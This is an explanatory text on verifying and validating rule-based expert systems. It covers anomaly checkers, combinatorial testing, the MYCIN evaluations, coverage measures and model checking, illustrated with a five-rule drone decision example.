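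Preece's group at Concordia University in Montreal developed COVER, which also looked for gaps across chains. A table like ONCOCIN's can report gaps that never occur. Suppose the rules are "if the link is up, continue", "if the link is down, mark the flight as interrupted" and "if the flight is interrupted, return home". A table for the aircraft's action has an empty row for a flight that has lost its link but is not marked as interrupted. COVER would not report this row, because it can follow the chain and establish that a flight that loses its link is always marked as interrupted.

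Full tables also become enormous. One of the rule bases that Preece's group checked had 144 rules and 49 quantities with three possible values each, which gives 3⁴⁹ combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²³. COVER examined only about 11,000. It tried small combinations first and, when no rule covered one, skipped the larger combinations containing it. It also combined only quantities that already appeared together in a rule or a chain of rules, so it may miss a gap that arises because the rule author overlooked a connection between two quantities.

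### The aircraft's sixteen situations

The aircraft's rule base is small enough to check completely. Suppose its five rules have no order and there is no default action, so every rule whose condition holds issues its instruction. Suppose also that someone has declared landing, returning home and evading incompatible. The table shows which instructions the rules issue in each situation.

| Link lost (L) | Battery low (B) | Site reported clear (C) | No traffic | Traffic close (T) |
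|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | *No rule* | Evade |
| No | No | Yes | *No rule* | Evade |
| No | Yes | No | Return | **Return, evade** |
| No | Yes | Yes | Land | **Land, evade** |
| Yes | No | No | Return | **Return, evade** |
| Yes | No | Yes | Return | **Return, evade** |
| Yes | Yes | No | **Return, land** | **Return, land, evade** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Land | **Land, evade** |

Seven of the sixteen situations give a single conclusion, seven give conflicting conclusions (in bold), and two match no rule.

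CHECK's method would find none of the conflicts, because no two of the rules have the same conditions, but KB-Reducer's would find them all. Its label for returning home would contain the sets {L, ¬B} and {B, ¬C}, from R1 and R3. Its label for landing would contain {B, C} and {L, B}, from R2 and R5. Three of the four ways to combine a set from each label are impossible, because they require the battery to be both low and not low, or the site to be both clear and not clear. The fourth combines {B, ¬C} with {L, B}, so R3 and R5 conflict when the aircraft has a lost link, a low battery and no report of a clear site. The label for evading is {T}, and traffic can appear in any situation, so R4 conflicts with each of the other rules.

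The two gaps are effectively one, differing only in whether the site is clear. In both, the link is up, the battery is fine and there is no traffic, so the aircraft should continue its mission.

Restoring the order R4, R5, R2, R3, R1 removes all seven conflicts, because the engine fires only the first matching rule. Restoring the default of continuing the mission fills both gaps, so every situation has exactly one action. Each of the five rules fires in at least one situation, and deleting any of them would change the aircraft's action in at least one. The only remaining defects a strict checker could report are two unnecessary conditions. R3 doesn't need "not C", because earlier rules cover every case of a low battery and a clear site. R1 doesn't need "not B", because earlier rules cover every case of a lost link and a low battery.

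The aircraft still lands on a site that nobody has reported clear, and this is all that R5 adds. If the author deleted R5, R2 would still land the aircraft whenever the link was lost, the battery was low and the site was clear. If the site was not reported clear, R3 would send the aircraft home.

Moving R5 below R3 would have the same effect as deleting it. Whenever the battery was low, R2 or R3 would fire first, so R5 would never fire and the aircraft would land only on sites reported clear. A checker would then report R5 as a rule that cannot fire. The reordered list would avoid the doubtful landing but have one more anomaly than the original.

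Consistency and completeness together therefore guarantee that every situation has one answer, but not that the answer is right or safe. To rule out the landing, someone has to state the requirement that the aircraft never lands unless the site is reported clear, and then prove that the rules satisfy it.

The anomaly check is still useful here if it ignores the order. It then reports a conflict between R3 and R5 that the order had hidden, in exactly the situation that leads to the doubtful landing. The 1992 survey similarly argues that a tool should warn about subsumed rules even when the firing order makes them harmless, because the order may be an unstated assumption that fails when the rules run on a different engine.

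### What checkers found in working systems

Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* describes running COVER on five rule bases from different organizations. The developers had already tested these rule bases, usually on many cases, and delivered them to users. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the number of anomalies in four of the five.

| System and purpose | Rules | Redundancy | Conflict | Circularity | Gaps |
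|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR: diagnosing faults in an astronaut's jet backpack | 105 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES: choosing an adhesive tape | 150 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN: planning patients' care | 350 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1: diagnosing equipment faults for Bell Canada | 550 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Some of these were serious faults. In the backpack system, a NASA prototype, one rule was supposed to report a failure to correct the astronaut's roll. Its conditions included "automatic attitude hold off" and "gyro on", which could not both be true, so the rule could never fire. The rule's author had typed "off" instead of "on". In DISPLAN, one rule set "going home" to "no" for homeless patients. Another set every category of home assessment to "irrelevant" for the same patients, and "going home" was one of those categories. Each rule is reasonable by itself, and a reader would have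 to know the list of categories to notice the conflict.

Other reports were false alarms, and Preece and Shinghal found three common kinds. In some pairs of rules, one subsumed the other, but the engine always tried the more specific one first. Some loops were deliberate. Some gaps were situations in which the system was supposed to do nothing. COVER also reported a missing rule in DMS1 for a fuse that had not blown but that the technician had replaced. This case would not arise, because a technician has no reason to replace a working fuse. The published counts show no gaps for DMS1, so they seem to leave out some harmless reports.

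Preece and Shinghal thought the simplest checks were the most useful. These look for unused inputs, unusable conclusions and conditions that nothing can satisfy. They run quickly and usually point to real mistakes. However, Preece and Shinghal were assessing their own tool, and they acknowledged that five systems were not a representative sample.

A later experiment was better controlled. In *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997), Preece, Talbot and Vignollet planted a total of 77 faults across three copies of GIBUS, a 207-rule system developed for the European Space Agency to monitor satellite batteries. The people who invented the faults tried to ignore what the tools could detect. The researchers then searched each copy with a consistency checker, a simple completeness checker and a set of automatically generated tests.

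Together, the three methods found 55 of the 77 faults, or 71%. The consistency checker found 30, the completeness checker 26 and testing 25. The paper emphasizes how well the methods complemented each other, and 31 of the faults were found by only one method, but the other 24 were found by more than one, which is a considerable overlap. The two checkers alone found 45 faults, or 58%.

The methods found some kinds of fault much more often than others. They found all 13 references to a wrong object and 13 of the 14 wrong attribute values. The completeness checker found five of the six deleted rules, and the other methods found none. But the methods found only one of the ten wrong numbers, through testing. A wrong number usually leaves the structure of a rule intact. For example, setting the aircraft's low-battery threshold to 2% instead of 20% would not change the table of sixteen situations.

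Using the checkers also took less time than testing. For each copy of GIBUS, the researchers spent about two hours interpreting the consistency checker's results, four hours on the completeness checker's and two days on the test results. These figures exclude the time spent obtaining the declarations the checkers rely on, such as which values are incompatible.

The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms a developer should expect, because the researchers dismissed any anomaly that also appeared in the original, supposedly correct version of GIBUS. They also used that version to specify the inputs and outputs for the completeness checker. A developer with a new rule base has no correct version to consult and would have to investigate every report or ask an expert.

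Preece summarizes two other experiments, which had different results. At the University of Minnesota, a basic checker that only compared pairs of rules found between 19% and 38% of planted faults, depending on the stage of development at which they were introduced. Manual testing did much better, but the system had just 41 rules and was small enough to test exhaustively. At the company SAIC, groups of developers and experts searched two systems from the nuclear power industry. Groups with a checker based on COVER, or a simulated improvement of it, found almost twice as many faults as groups without one, took 18% less time, and reported half as many false alarms. So a good checker may reduce false alarms overall compared with people reading the rules unaided.

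### The cost of checking everything

The simplest checks take time roughly proportional to the number of rules, and comparing pairs of rules takes time proportional to the square of that number. A computer can handle both easily. Checking every combination of inputs can take far longer, because each additional yes/no input doubles the number of combinations. Four inputs give sixteen combinations, twenty give about a million and forty give about a trillion. Inputs with more than two values make the total grow even faster. Following every chain of rules can take just as long, because the number of chains can grow exponentially with their length.

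The usual reply is that real rule bases come nowhere near the worst case. Reaching it would require rules that distinguish between practically all the combinations, and nobody writes that many. On a 1980s workstation, KB-Reducer needed ten hours of computing time for a base of 570 rules and had to generate only 35,000 sets of inputs. Preece reports that Boeing ran a later version on seven of its systems without meeting the worst case, though the developers still found that it required a great deal of computation. In the systems that Preece and Shinghal checked, the chains of rules were short enough to make even exhaustive checks feasible. They suspected that short chains are common in practice but had only anecdotal evidence.

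Dividing the rules into groups also helps a great deal. ONCOCIN's contexts split one unmanageably large table into many small ones, and declaring some combinations impossible removes further rows. But grouping works only if the rules divide naturally. Preece's team had two rule bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules set the same quantity and would have gone into the same table. Checking one group at a time can also mislead, because a rule that is redundant within its group may be needed elsewhere.

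For some rule languages, no amount of computing time can guarantee a complete check. Rules with variables, such as "for every patient x", belong to first-order logic, in which inconsistency is only semi-decidable. If a set of statements contains a contradiction, a program can eventually derive it. If there is none, the program may search forever, and nobody can tell whether it is about to finish. As Zhang and Luqi note, no algorithm can therefore find all the inconsistencies and redundancies in every first-order rule base. This limit doesn't apply to the aircraft's rules, or to any other rule base that only tests a fixed list of inputs with a fixed list of values. A complete check of such a rule base always finishes in principle, though it may take too long to be useful.

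### Rules whose meaning depends on the order

Most of these checkers treat a rule base as a set of statements that are all true at once. In production-rule languages such as CLIPS, rules are closer to instructions, because they can delete facts as well as add them. Zhang and Luqi give an example that amounts to "if A, add D" and "if B, remove D". Suppose A and B are both true and D is initially absent. If the first rule fires first, D is added and then removed. If the second fires first, it has nothing to remove, and D is present at the end. A logical check can detect that the two rules conflict, but predicting the outcome also requires knowing how the engine orders them.

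Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, analysed the backpack system's CLIPS code and concluded that it was an ordinary step-by-step procedure written as rules. Of the 104 rules they counted, 73 only recorded which thrusters should fire in response to which commands. About ten facts kept track of how far the diagnosis had got, and every diagnostic rule used at least two of them. Rushby and Crow thought it was impossible to understand this rule base without considering its engine, although developers often claim that readers can understand a rule base on its own.

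COVER nevertheless found the rule with the mistyped "off" in the same system, because a condition that can never be true is a fault whatever order the rules fire in. So an anomaly report can be valuable even for a program that depends heavily on order. A clean report is much weaker evidence, since the check does not examine what happens when rules fire in sequence and change the facts that other rules use. The 1992 survey recommends keeping a separate, order-independent description of the knowledge and checking that instead. The developers then have to show that the program they run matches that description.

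## Testing rule bases and judging them against experts

A static checker examines only the rules, so it can't show that the program carrying them out is correct. Developers check this by running the program on test cases and comparing its decisions with the ones they expected. If the expected decision was derived from the rules, a failed test means the code doesn't follow them, but if it came from an expert, the code may be following the rules and the rules may be wrong.

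### Testing the code against its rules

Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues (2018), in *Pseudo-exhaustive Verification of Rule Based Systems*, point out that a simple expression in a rule may become thousands of lines of code, any of which could contain a mistake. The obvious tests set the inputs used in a rule and check that its action follows, but they don't show whether the program also takes that action when no rule requires it. Checking every combination of inputs is impractical, since even 50 yes/no inputs have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

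The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a method called pseudo-exhaustive testing, which tries every combination of the values that a decision depends on, but not every combination of all the inputs. Kuhn, Hu and colleagues, in *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, apply it to access control, where rules grant or deny access to a resource according to facts such as whether the user is an employee. The method has three steps:

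1. Rewrite the conditions for granting access as a list of alternatives, each consisting of at most k conditions that must all hold. In "a and b, or c and d", there are two alternatives and k is 2. Logicians call this form k-DNF, for disjunctive normal form.
2. Write one positive test for each alternative, in which that alternative holds and no other does. The program should grant access.
3. Generate negative tests, in which no alternative holds. Together they must include every combination of k input values that can occur without satisfying an alternative. The program should deny access every time.

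The restriction in the second step prevents masking. Suppose the code for "a and b" is broken. If the test for it also set c and d to "yes", the program would grant access because of c and d, and the tester would not notice the fault.

The negative tests form a covering array, which is a table with a row for each test and a column for each input. In any k columns, every possible combination of k values appears at least once. For three yes/no inputs and k = 2, four rows are enough. One row has "no" for every input, and each of the other three has "yes" for a different pair of inputs. The reduction compared with exhaustive testing grows quickly with the number of inputs. LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing* shows an array that covers all three-way combinations of ten yes/no inputs in 13 tests, where exhaustive testing would need 1,024. For negative tests, the generator must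 also leave out any row that would satisfy an alternative.

One negative test can check many combinations, because the program denies access only after every alternative has failed. A test with 50 inputs contains 19,600 three-way combinations, and the program would fail the test if any one of them caused the code to grant access wrongly.

The method also solves the oracle problem, which is how to determine the correct answer for each test. A person can work out perhaps a few hundred answers by hand, but the method makes this unnecessary because every positive test should end in "grant" and every negative test in "deny".

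### How the number of tests grows

Kuhn and colleagues published test counts for rule sets of various sizes. The figures below are for 20 rules with four alternatives each, which gives 80 positive tests. Each rule has its own covering array of negative tests.

| Conditions per alternative (k) | Values per input | Inputs | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50 | 80 | 720 |
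| 3 | 2 | 100 | 80 | 900 |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 80 | 6,120 |
| 3 | 6 | 50 | 80 | 20,820 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 | 80 | 1,960 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 | 80 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 80 | 36,420 |
| 4 | 6 | 50 | 80 | 187,860 |

Adding inputs requires few extra tests, because the length of a covering array grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. According to the abstract of *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, 45 tests cover all three-way combinations of 100 yes/no inputs, and 57 cover those of 300. Longer alternatives and inputs with more values require many more tests. If each input has v values, an array that covers all k-way combinations needs at least vᵏ rows. With six values per input, going from k = 3 to k = 4 multiplies the number of negative tests by nine.

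NIST now supports alternatives of up to seven conditions, and it has built a prototype, ComXAI, that uses combinations of input values to explain decisions. Many rules fit within the seven-condition limit, but a late rule in a long ordered list may exceed it, because the rule also carries the unwritten conditions that no earlier rule applied.

### Why small combinations find most faults

The rules determine k, but faulty code may depend on more inputs than the rules do. If a program wrongly grants access only when seven particular inputs have particular values, tests of three-way combinations will probably miss the fault. The case for the method therefore depends on evidence that most faults involve fewer inputs. Kuhn and Okun report in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software* that tests of all pairs of values typically detect 50% to 75% of faults. In their earlier studies of failures, combinations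 of four to six values were enough to detect every failure.

Kuhn and Okun tried the approach on one module of TCAS, the airborne collision avoidance system. The module takes 12 inputs describing two aircraft and produces one of three outputs. Other researchers had made 41 faulty versions of it, mostly by changing one detail, such as replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than". Three of these were duplicates or harmless, leaving 38 distinct faults.

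Several inputs were numbers, so Kuhn and Okun divided each input's range into classes and tested one value from each class. The paper gives 230,400 possible combinations, although the values it lists would give 460,800. To find the expected outputs, they used a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a model. They gave it a model of the module and the claim that a certain combination of inputs never leads to a certain output. If the claim was false, the checker produced a counterexample, which served as a test case that included the expected output.

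| Combinations covered | Tests | Faults found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 156 | 20 (53%) |
| Three-way | 461 | 28 (74%) |
| Four-way | 1,450 | 34 (89%) |
| Five-way | 4,309 | 38 (100%) |
| Six-way | 11,094 | 38 (100%) |

The last column is cumulative. By themselves, the five-way tests found 36 faults and the six-way tests found 37. A larger set can miss a fault that a smaller one catches, because the model checker chooses arbitrary values for any input a combination doesn't mention, and those values sometimes expose a fault by chance. Pairwise tests alone would have missed nearly half the faults in this safety-related module, though Kuhn and Okun suspected that the planted faults were harder to find than real ones, since faults in the large systems they had studied needed smaller combinations.

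The experiment had no comparison with random tests, which are much easier to produce. *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies* made that comparison by planting faults in access-control policies. Some of its combinatorial strategies found considerably more of these faults than the same number of random tests, but others did not. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) uses covering arrays for inputs with a few distinct values and a separate search for continuous inputs. It also recommends random tests, in case a fault depends on more inputs than the array covers.

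Some faults do not depend on the number of inputs. According to a 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, timing and the division of numbers into classes can still cause problems. In the running example, a tester who sets "battery low" to "yes" never runs the code that turns a voltage into that "yes". These tests would therefore miss the wrong battery threshold, just as a static checker does.

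### How the aircraft passes its tests

The aircraft's rules can be rewritten in NIST's form. In the order R4, R5, R2, R3, R1, the aircraft lands if there is no traffic, the battery is low, and either the link is lost or someone has reported the site clear. In symbols, landing is ¬T ∧ B ∧ (L ∨ C), which gives two alternatives of three conditions each:

- ¬T ∧ B ∧ L, which comes from R5
- ¬T ∧ B ∧ C, which comes from R2

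There are therefore two positive tests. To avoid masking, the test of the first alternative must make the second false, so it sets C to "no". With that setting, the test reproduces the doubtful landing, and its expected answer is "land".

Code that follows R5 passes this test and the second positive test, which has a working link and a clear site. If a cautious programmer had made the aircraft return home instead, the code would fail the first test, and the report would list the safer behaviour as a fault.

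The negative tests find mistakes in the code. Thirteen of the sixteen situations should not lead to a landing, and nine of these are enough to cover every three-way combination that can occur without a landing. If a programmer implemented R2 as "B *or* C", the program would wrongly land in one of the nine tests, which has a working link, a good battery, a clear site and no traffic.

The eleven tests still leave five situations untried. In one of them, the link is lost, the battery is low, the site is clear and there is no traffic. Neither positive test can use this situation because both alternatives hold, and no negative test can use it because the aircraft should land. With four inputs, it is simpler to try all sixteen situations, but with fifty, a tester has to accept some such gaps.

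More tests of the same kind would not reveal the doubtful landing as a fault, because the expected answers would still come from the rules. Likewise, the expected answers in a test derived from the TCAS logic would not have included the reversal that might have prevented the Überlingen collision.

### MYCIN against physicians

To find a wrong rule, somebody has to judge the system's decisions without relying on its rules. MYCIN's developers asked infectious disease specialists to judge its advice in three studies. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the developers' own account, reports that the specialists approved about 75% of the advice in each of the first two. This disappointed the developers, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve at least 90% of cases before anyone used MYCIN on patients. But they did not know what score a human specialist would get. The specialists also knew they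 were judging a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

The third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), dealt with both problems. It compared MYCIN with physicians on ten past cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose difficult cases with a range of causes. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed antibiotics from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

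Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which were in random order and a standard format. The specialists did not know that any came from a computer. Each specialist also wrote down what they would have prescribed. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist thought it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases approved by most evaluators | Cases with a treatable infection left uncovered |
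|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

MYCIN was rated highest, but it beat the best Stanford specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every infection, but they were less selective than MYCIN and often prescribed several drugs where one or none would have been enough.

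The developers later scored each evaluator by matching the evaluator's own recommendation with a prescription that the others had rated. The evaluators averaged 70%, and half of them scored higher than all ten prescribers. The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists for this kind of case, but weaker evidence that it was better than specialists in general.

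### When the experts disagree

The evaluators disagreed so often that it is hard to say what a perfect score would have been. On average, two evaluators agreed 59% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable, compared with about 50% if they had approved the same overall share at random. For 53 of the 100 prescriptions, neither approval nor rejection had a two-thirds majority.

One of MYCIN's three failures resulted from a split among the evaluators. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the evaluators. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. MYCIN's prescription therefore lacked a majority.

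The developers considered whether the disagreement came from a few odd cases, stricter evaluators, or rival schools of thought, but none of these explained much of it. The evaluators were also inconsistent with themselves in 37 of the 800 ratings. Sometimes they rejected a prescription identical to their own, or rated two identical prescriptions differently. They were probably reacting to the doses, which their instructions told them to ignore.

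MYCIN's developers counted the program as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both were wrong. They rejected two other standards: what happened to the patient, and which organism the laboratory eventually found. Patients sometimes die despite the best treatment and recover despite the wrong one. If the organism turns out to be a rare one that no expert would have suspected, it is unfair to count the program's reasonable guess as a mistake. Agreement with experts is a sensible test of whether a program has captured their opinion, but it can't detect an error that the experts share.

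The choice of cases also affects the result. Yu and colleagues chose hard cases because a random sample might have contained mostly routine meningitis, which would not have tested anyone's abilities. They thought evaluators would have agreed more often about routine cases. The scores therefore describe performance on difficult cases, not how often MYCIN would have been right in an ordinary week at a hospital. The study also did not test whether physicians would use the advice or whether patients would benefit.

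An autonomous system can also score well on average despite getting its most important decision wrong. Suppose a panel of pilots reviewed all sixteen of the aircraft's decisions and objected only to the landing on an uncleared site. The rule base would score 94%, above the 90% that MYCIN's developers had originally wanted. Yu and colleagues partly avoided this problem by counting uncovered infections separately from the ratings. Evaluators could likewise count the aircraft's dangerous decisions separately.

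### Which rules the tests used

Ten test cases, however well chosen, exercise only some of a program's rules, and the resulting score does not measure the others. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes a survey by NASA and IBM in which more than 60% of projects had particular trouble determining how much of their rule base they had tested. The developers of one prototype, which helped flight controllers monitor the space shuttle's electrical systems, ran some simulations and about ten special cases, and considered testing finished if the program passed all the special cases.

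Barr (1999), in *Applications of rule-base coverage measures to expert system evaluation*, proposes five measures of how much of a rule base a set of tests has used. They treat the rules as a network that links inputs to intermediate conclusions and then to final ones:

- **Each-class:** the tests reach every final conclusion.
- **Each-hypoth:** they also reach every intermediate conclusion.
- **Each-class-every-sub:** they use every intermediate conclusion on the way to each final conclusion it can lead to.
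- **Each-class-every-finding:** they do the same for every input.
- **All-edges:** they use every link in the network at least once.

Barr's tool, TRUBAC, runs the tests and lists the links that none of them used. It can also construct inputs that would use those links. An expert then checks whether such inputs could occur in practice. If they could not, the rules involved need review.

Barr applied the tool to a 76-rule prototype of AI/RHEUM, a system for diagnosing rheumatic diseases. A static check removed five rules. Barr then assumed the available test cases were complete and used the coverage results to remove another 20 rules, along with 15 conditions from the rules that remained. Altogether, the rule base shrank by about a third.

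So more than a quarter of the remaining rules were not needed for a set of tests that someone was prepared to treat as complete. Those rules may have been left over from earlier versions, or they may have dealt with rare diseases missing from the tests. In the second case, removing them made the program worse without lowering its score. Barr notes that the developer or an expert has to decide which explanation is right, because the coverage results are the same in both cases.

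Researchers have since applied similar measures to XACML, a standard language for access-control rules. In *Automated Coverage-Based Testing of XACML Policies*, Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2018) had particular success with modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a rule can change the outcome by itself. *A Formal Validation Approach for XACML 3.0 Access Control Policy* reports that the parts left uncovered in its example included a path that no request could follow, which was an inaccuracy in the policy but not a security flaw.

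Tests can achieve high coverage and still miss the dangerous situation. The following five tests fire each of the aircraft's rules once, which satisfies even Barr's strictest measure.

| Link lost | Battery low | Site reported clear | Traffic close | Rule that fires | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes | R4 | Evade |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | R5 | Land |
| No | Yes | Yes | No | R2 | Land |
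| No | Yes | No | No | R3 | Return home |
| Yes | No | No | No | R1 | Return home |

A pilot would probably approve all five decisions. R5 fires, but the site happens to be clear, so the landing looks sensible. Neither Barr's measures nor modified condition/decision coverage of R5 requires a test of R5 with an uncleared site, because R5 doesn't mention the site.

NIST's first positive test includes that situation, but its expected answer comes from R5. The two approaches are therefore more useful together. The developers could generate the tests from the rules, remove the expected answers, and ask pilots what the aircraft should do in each case, including the situation behind the doubtful landing.

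The pilots might disagree, because there are reasonable arguments both for landing at once and for flying home. Someone responsible for the aircraft would then have to decide what it must do and write that down, which would also give the developers a requirement to check the rules against.

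## Proving properties of rule-based decision-makers

Once someone has decided what the aircraft must do when the link is lost, the battery is low and nobody has reported the site clear, the developers can try to prove that the rules comply. A proof covers every situation in the model, including those that no tester would think of. But it needs a requirement precise enough to write in logic, and many expert systems were built without one.

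### How badly may it perform?

Rushby (1988), in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems*, proposed a way around the missing specifications. Some requirements on an expert system, such as its input formats and speed, are no harder to specify than for ordinary software. Competence is harder, so he divided it into desired and minimum competence. Desired competence is how well the system should perform, and it may be impossible to state more exactly than "as well as the factory's experts". Minimum competence is how badly the system is allowed to perform. Rushby wrote that the important question for many systems is "how badly can it fail?", and this minimum can often be stated exactly.

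His main example was AALPS, a program that planned how to load army vehicles and equipment onto transport aircraft. An optimal plan is hard to define and hard to recognize. But if the crew will drop the equipment by parachute, the aircraft must stay balanced while they move each item to the door and release it. That requirement is easy to state, and a separate program could test any plan against it by calculating the centre of gravity at every stage. A proof about AALPS itself could show that every plan it produces meets the requirement.

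It may be possible to rule out some terrible answers even when nobody can define the right one. For example, a system that classifies aircraft as friendly or hostile has no independent definition of "hostile" to meet, but Rushby suggested requiring it to classify an aircraft as hostile whenever that aircraft's fire-control radar has locked on, whatever the other evidence. He mentions a claim that British ships in the Falklands War did not treat incoming Exocet missiles as hostile because the missiles' radar signature belonged to an ally, France.

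To show what such a proof involves, Rushby used a toy rule base for packing groceries. One rule adds large items to bags that are empty or hold only large items. A second does the same for medium items. A third adds small items to any bag that isn't full. A bag is full when it holds six large items, twelve medium items, 24 small items or an equivalent mixture. Large items weigh up to four pounds and the others up to two, and a bag may break at 30 pounds. With six products and up to 100 items, there are about 8 × 10⁷⁷ possible orders, so nobody could test them all. The proof instead takes two steps:

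1. Show that the starting state is safe. All the bags are empty, so it is.
2. Assume that every bag weighs less than 30 pounds, and show that no rule can change that.

The rules for large and medium items pass, because six large items or twelve medium items weigh at most 24 pounds. The rule for small items fails. A bag of 14 small items can weigh 28 pounds and still be far from full, so the rule may add another item and bring the weight to 30 pounds. The shop needs either stronger bags or a stricter rule for small items.

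This method, called induction, needs only one argument per rule, however many orders are possible. A failed argument may not reveal a real fault, because the state it starts from might never occur. If so, the analyst has to prove that the state is impossible and add that to the assumptions. Here the fault is real, since a customer can trigger it just by buying fifteen heavy small items.

### From rules to a transition system

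A model checker automatically searches for a bad state. To use one on a rule base, somebody first has to describe the rules as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, the states in which the system may start, and the steps between states.

For the running example, a state can consist of the four inputs and the current action. The inputs have 16 possible combinations and there are four actions (continue, return home, land and evade), which gives 64 conceivable states. The rules allow only one action for each combination of inputs, so the aircraft can reach only 16 of these states. If the model places no limits on how the inputs change, each of the 16 states can be followed by any of the 16, including itself, which gives 256 possible steps.

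Developers usually write the requirements in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

- □p means that p is true now and always will be.
- ◇p means that p is true now or will be at some later point.
- p U q means that q will eventually be true, and that p stays true until then.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as in □¬crash, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, as in ◇landed. A run violates a safety property as soon as the bad thing happens, but it violates a liveness property only if it stops or continues forever without the good thing happening.

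If the property holds on every branch, the checker reports success. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. A counterexample looks much like the traces that MYCIN printed, except that it records a possible run rather than an actual one. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) lists the automatic search and the fairly intuitive idea among the method's advantages. The main drawback is state-space explosion, in which the number of states becomes too large to search.

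### Never land unless the site is reported clear

In temporal logic, the requirement that the aircraft never lands unless someone has reported the site clear is □(land → C). With the rules in the order R4, R5, R2, R3, R1, a checker would find that it is false and might return this run:

| Step | Link lost (L) | Battery low (B) | Site reported clear (C) | Traffic close (T) | Rule that fires | Action |
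|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | None | Continue |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No | R1 | Return home |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | R5 | Land |

The model checker reports the doubtful landing from the earlier example as a violation, because someone has now specified what the aircraft must not do.

If the developers delete R5, the property holds, because only R2 can then land the aircraft, and it requires C.

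However, the requirement doesn't oblige the aircraft to land. Suppose the battery is low, the site is clear and the aircraft is descending under R2. If someone withdraws the report when the aircraft is five metres above the ground, R3 fires and it climbs away towards home. If the report keeps changing, the aircraft may alternate between descending and leaving until the battery runs out and it falls. □(land → C) would still be true, because the aircraft would never have chosen to land on an uncleared site.

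### Home or landed before the battery is empty

The developers therefore need a second requirement, that once the battery is low, the aircraft always reaches home or lands before the battery is empty, written □(B → (¬empty U (home ∨ landed))). The terms "empty", "home" and "landed" don't occur in the five rules. If the model places no limits on them, the checker will immediately find a counterexample, such as a battery that goes from low to empty in one step, or traffic that stays close forever and keeps R4 firing.

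To rule out such runs, the developers have to supply an environment model, meaning the assumptions about the surroundings on which the proof depends. Suppose the low-battery warning leaves t seconds of flight, home is d metres away, the aircraft flies at v metres per second through the air, the headwind is w, and the aircraft spends e seconds evading traffic without getting any closer to home. It gets home in time if

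d / (v − w) + e < t.

Take a warning that leaves ten minutes of flight, a distance of 6 kilometres and an airspeed of 15 metres per second.

| Headwind | Time spent evading | Time needed to get home | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 400 s | Yes |
| 4 m/s | None | 545 s | Yes |
| 6 m/s | None | 667 s | No |
| 3 m/s | 120 s | 620 s | No |

The rules are the same in every row. With no evasion, the aircraft gets home if the headwind stays below 5 metres per second, so a proof of the second requirement would have to assume that limit. In a stronger headwind, the proof would still be logically valid but would not apply to the flight.

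Deleting R5 also makes this requirement harder to meet. With R5, an aircraft with a lost link and a low battery landed straight away unless there was traffic, so the wind hardly mattered. Without R5, it has to fly 6 kilometres before landing if there is no clear site. The change that protects people on the ground therefore increases the chance that the aircraft won't get home. Developers can use a model checker to find this trade-off, but they need other grounds for deciding it. They might avoid some of the problem by replacing the fixed battery threshold with one that depends on the distance home, as in one of PX4's failsafes.

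### What a proof about an agent covers

Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their colleagues have applied model checking to much larger decision-makers, mostly belief-desire-intention agents. They had the same difficulty modelling the surroundings, since no model of the real world is complete. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by proving more about the agent and less about the world. It proves □B¬bad, where B now stands for "the agent believes", instead of □¬bad, which states that nothing bad ever happens. This shows that the agent never deliberately chooses something that its stored information marks as unsafe.

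To prove properties of the agent, engineers first work out which messages it can receive from its sensors and other components. The model checker then tries every combination of these messages, including impossible ones. This increases the number of states, but the result holds no matter what information arrives. Engineers analyse the control system separately to show, for example, that an order to turn right does turn the aircraft right. If they have reliable facts about the surroundings, they can add these afterwards as explicit assumptions and derive stronger conclusions.

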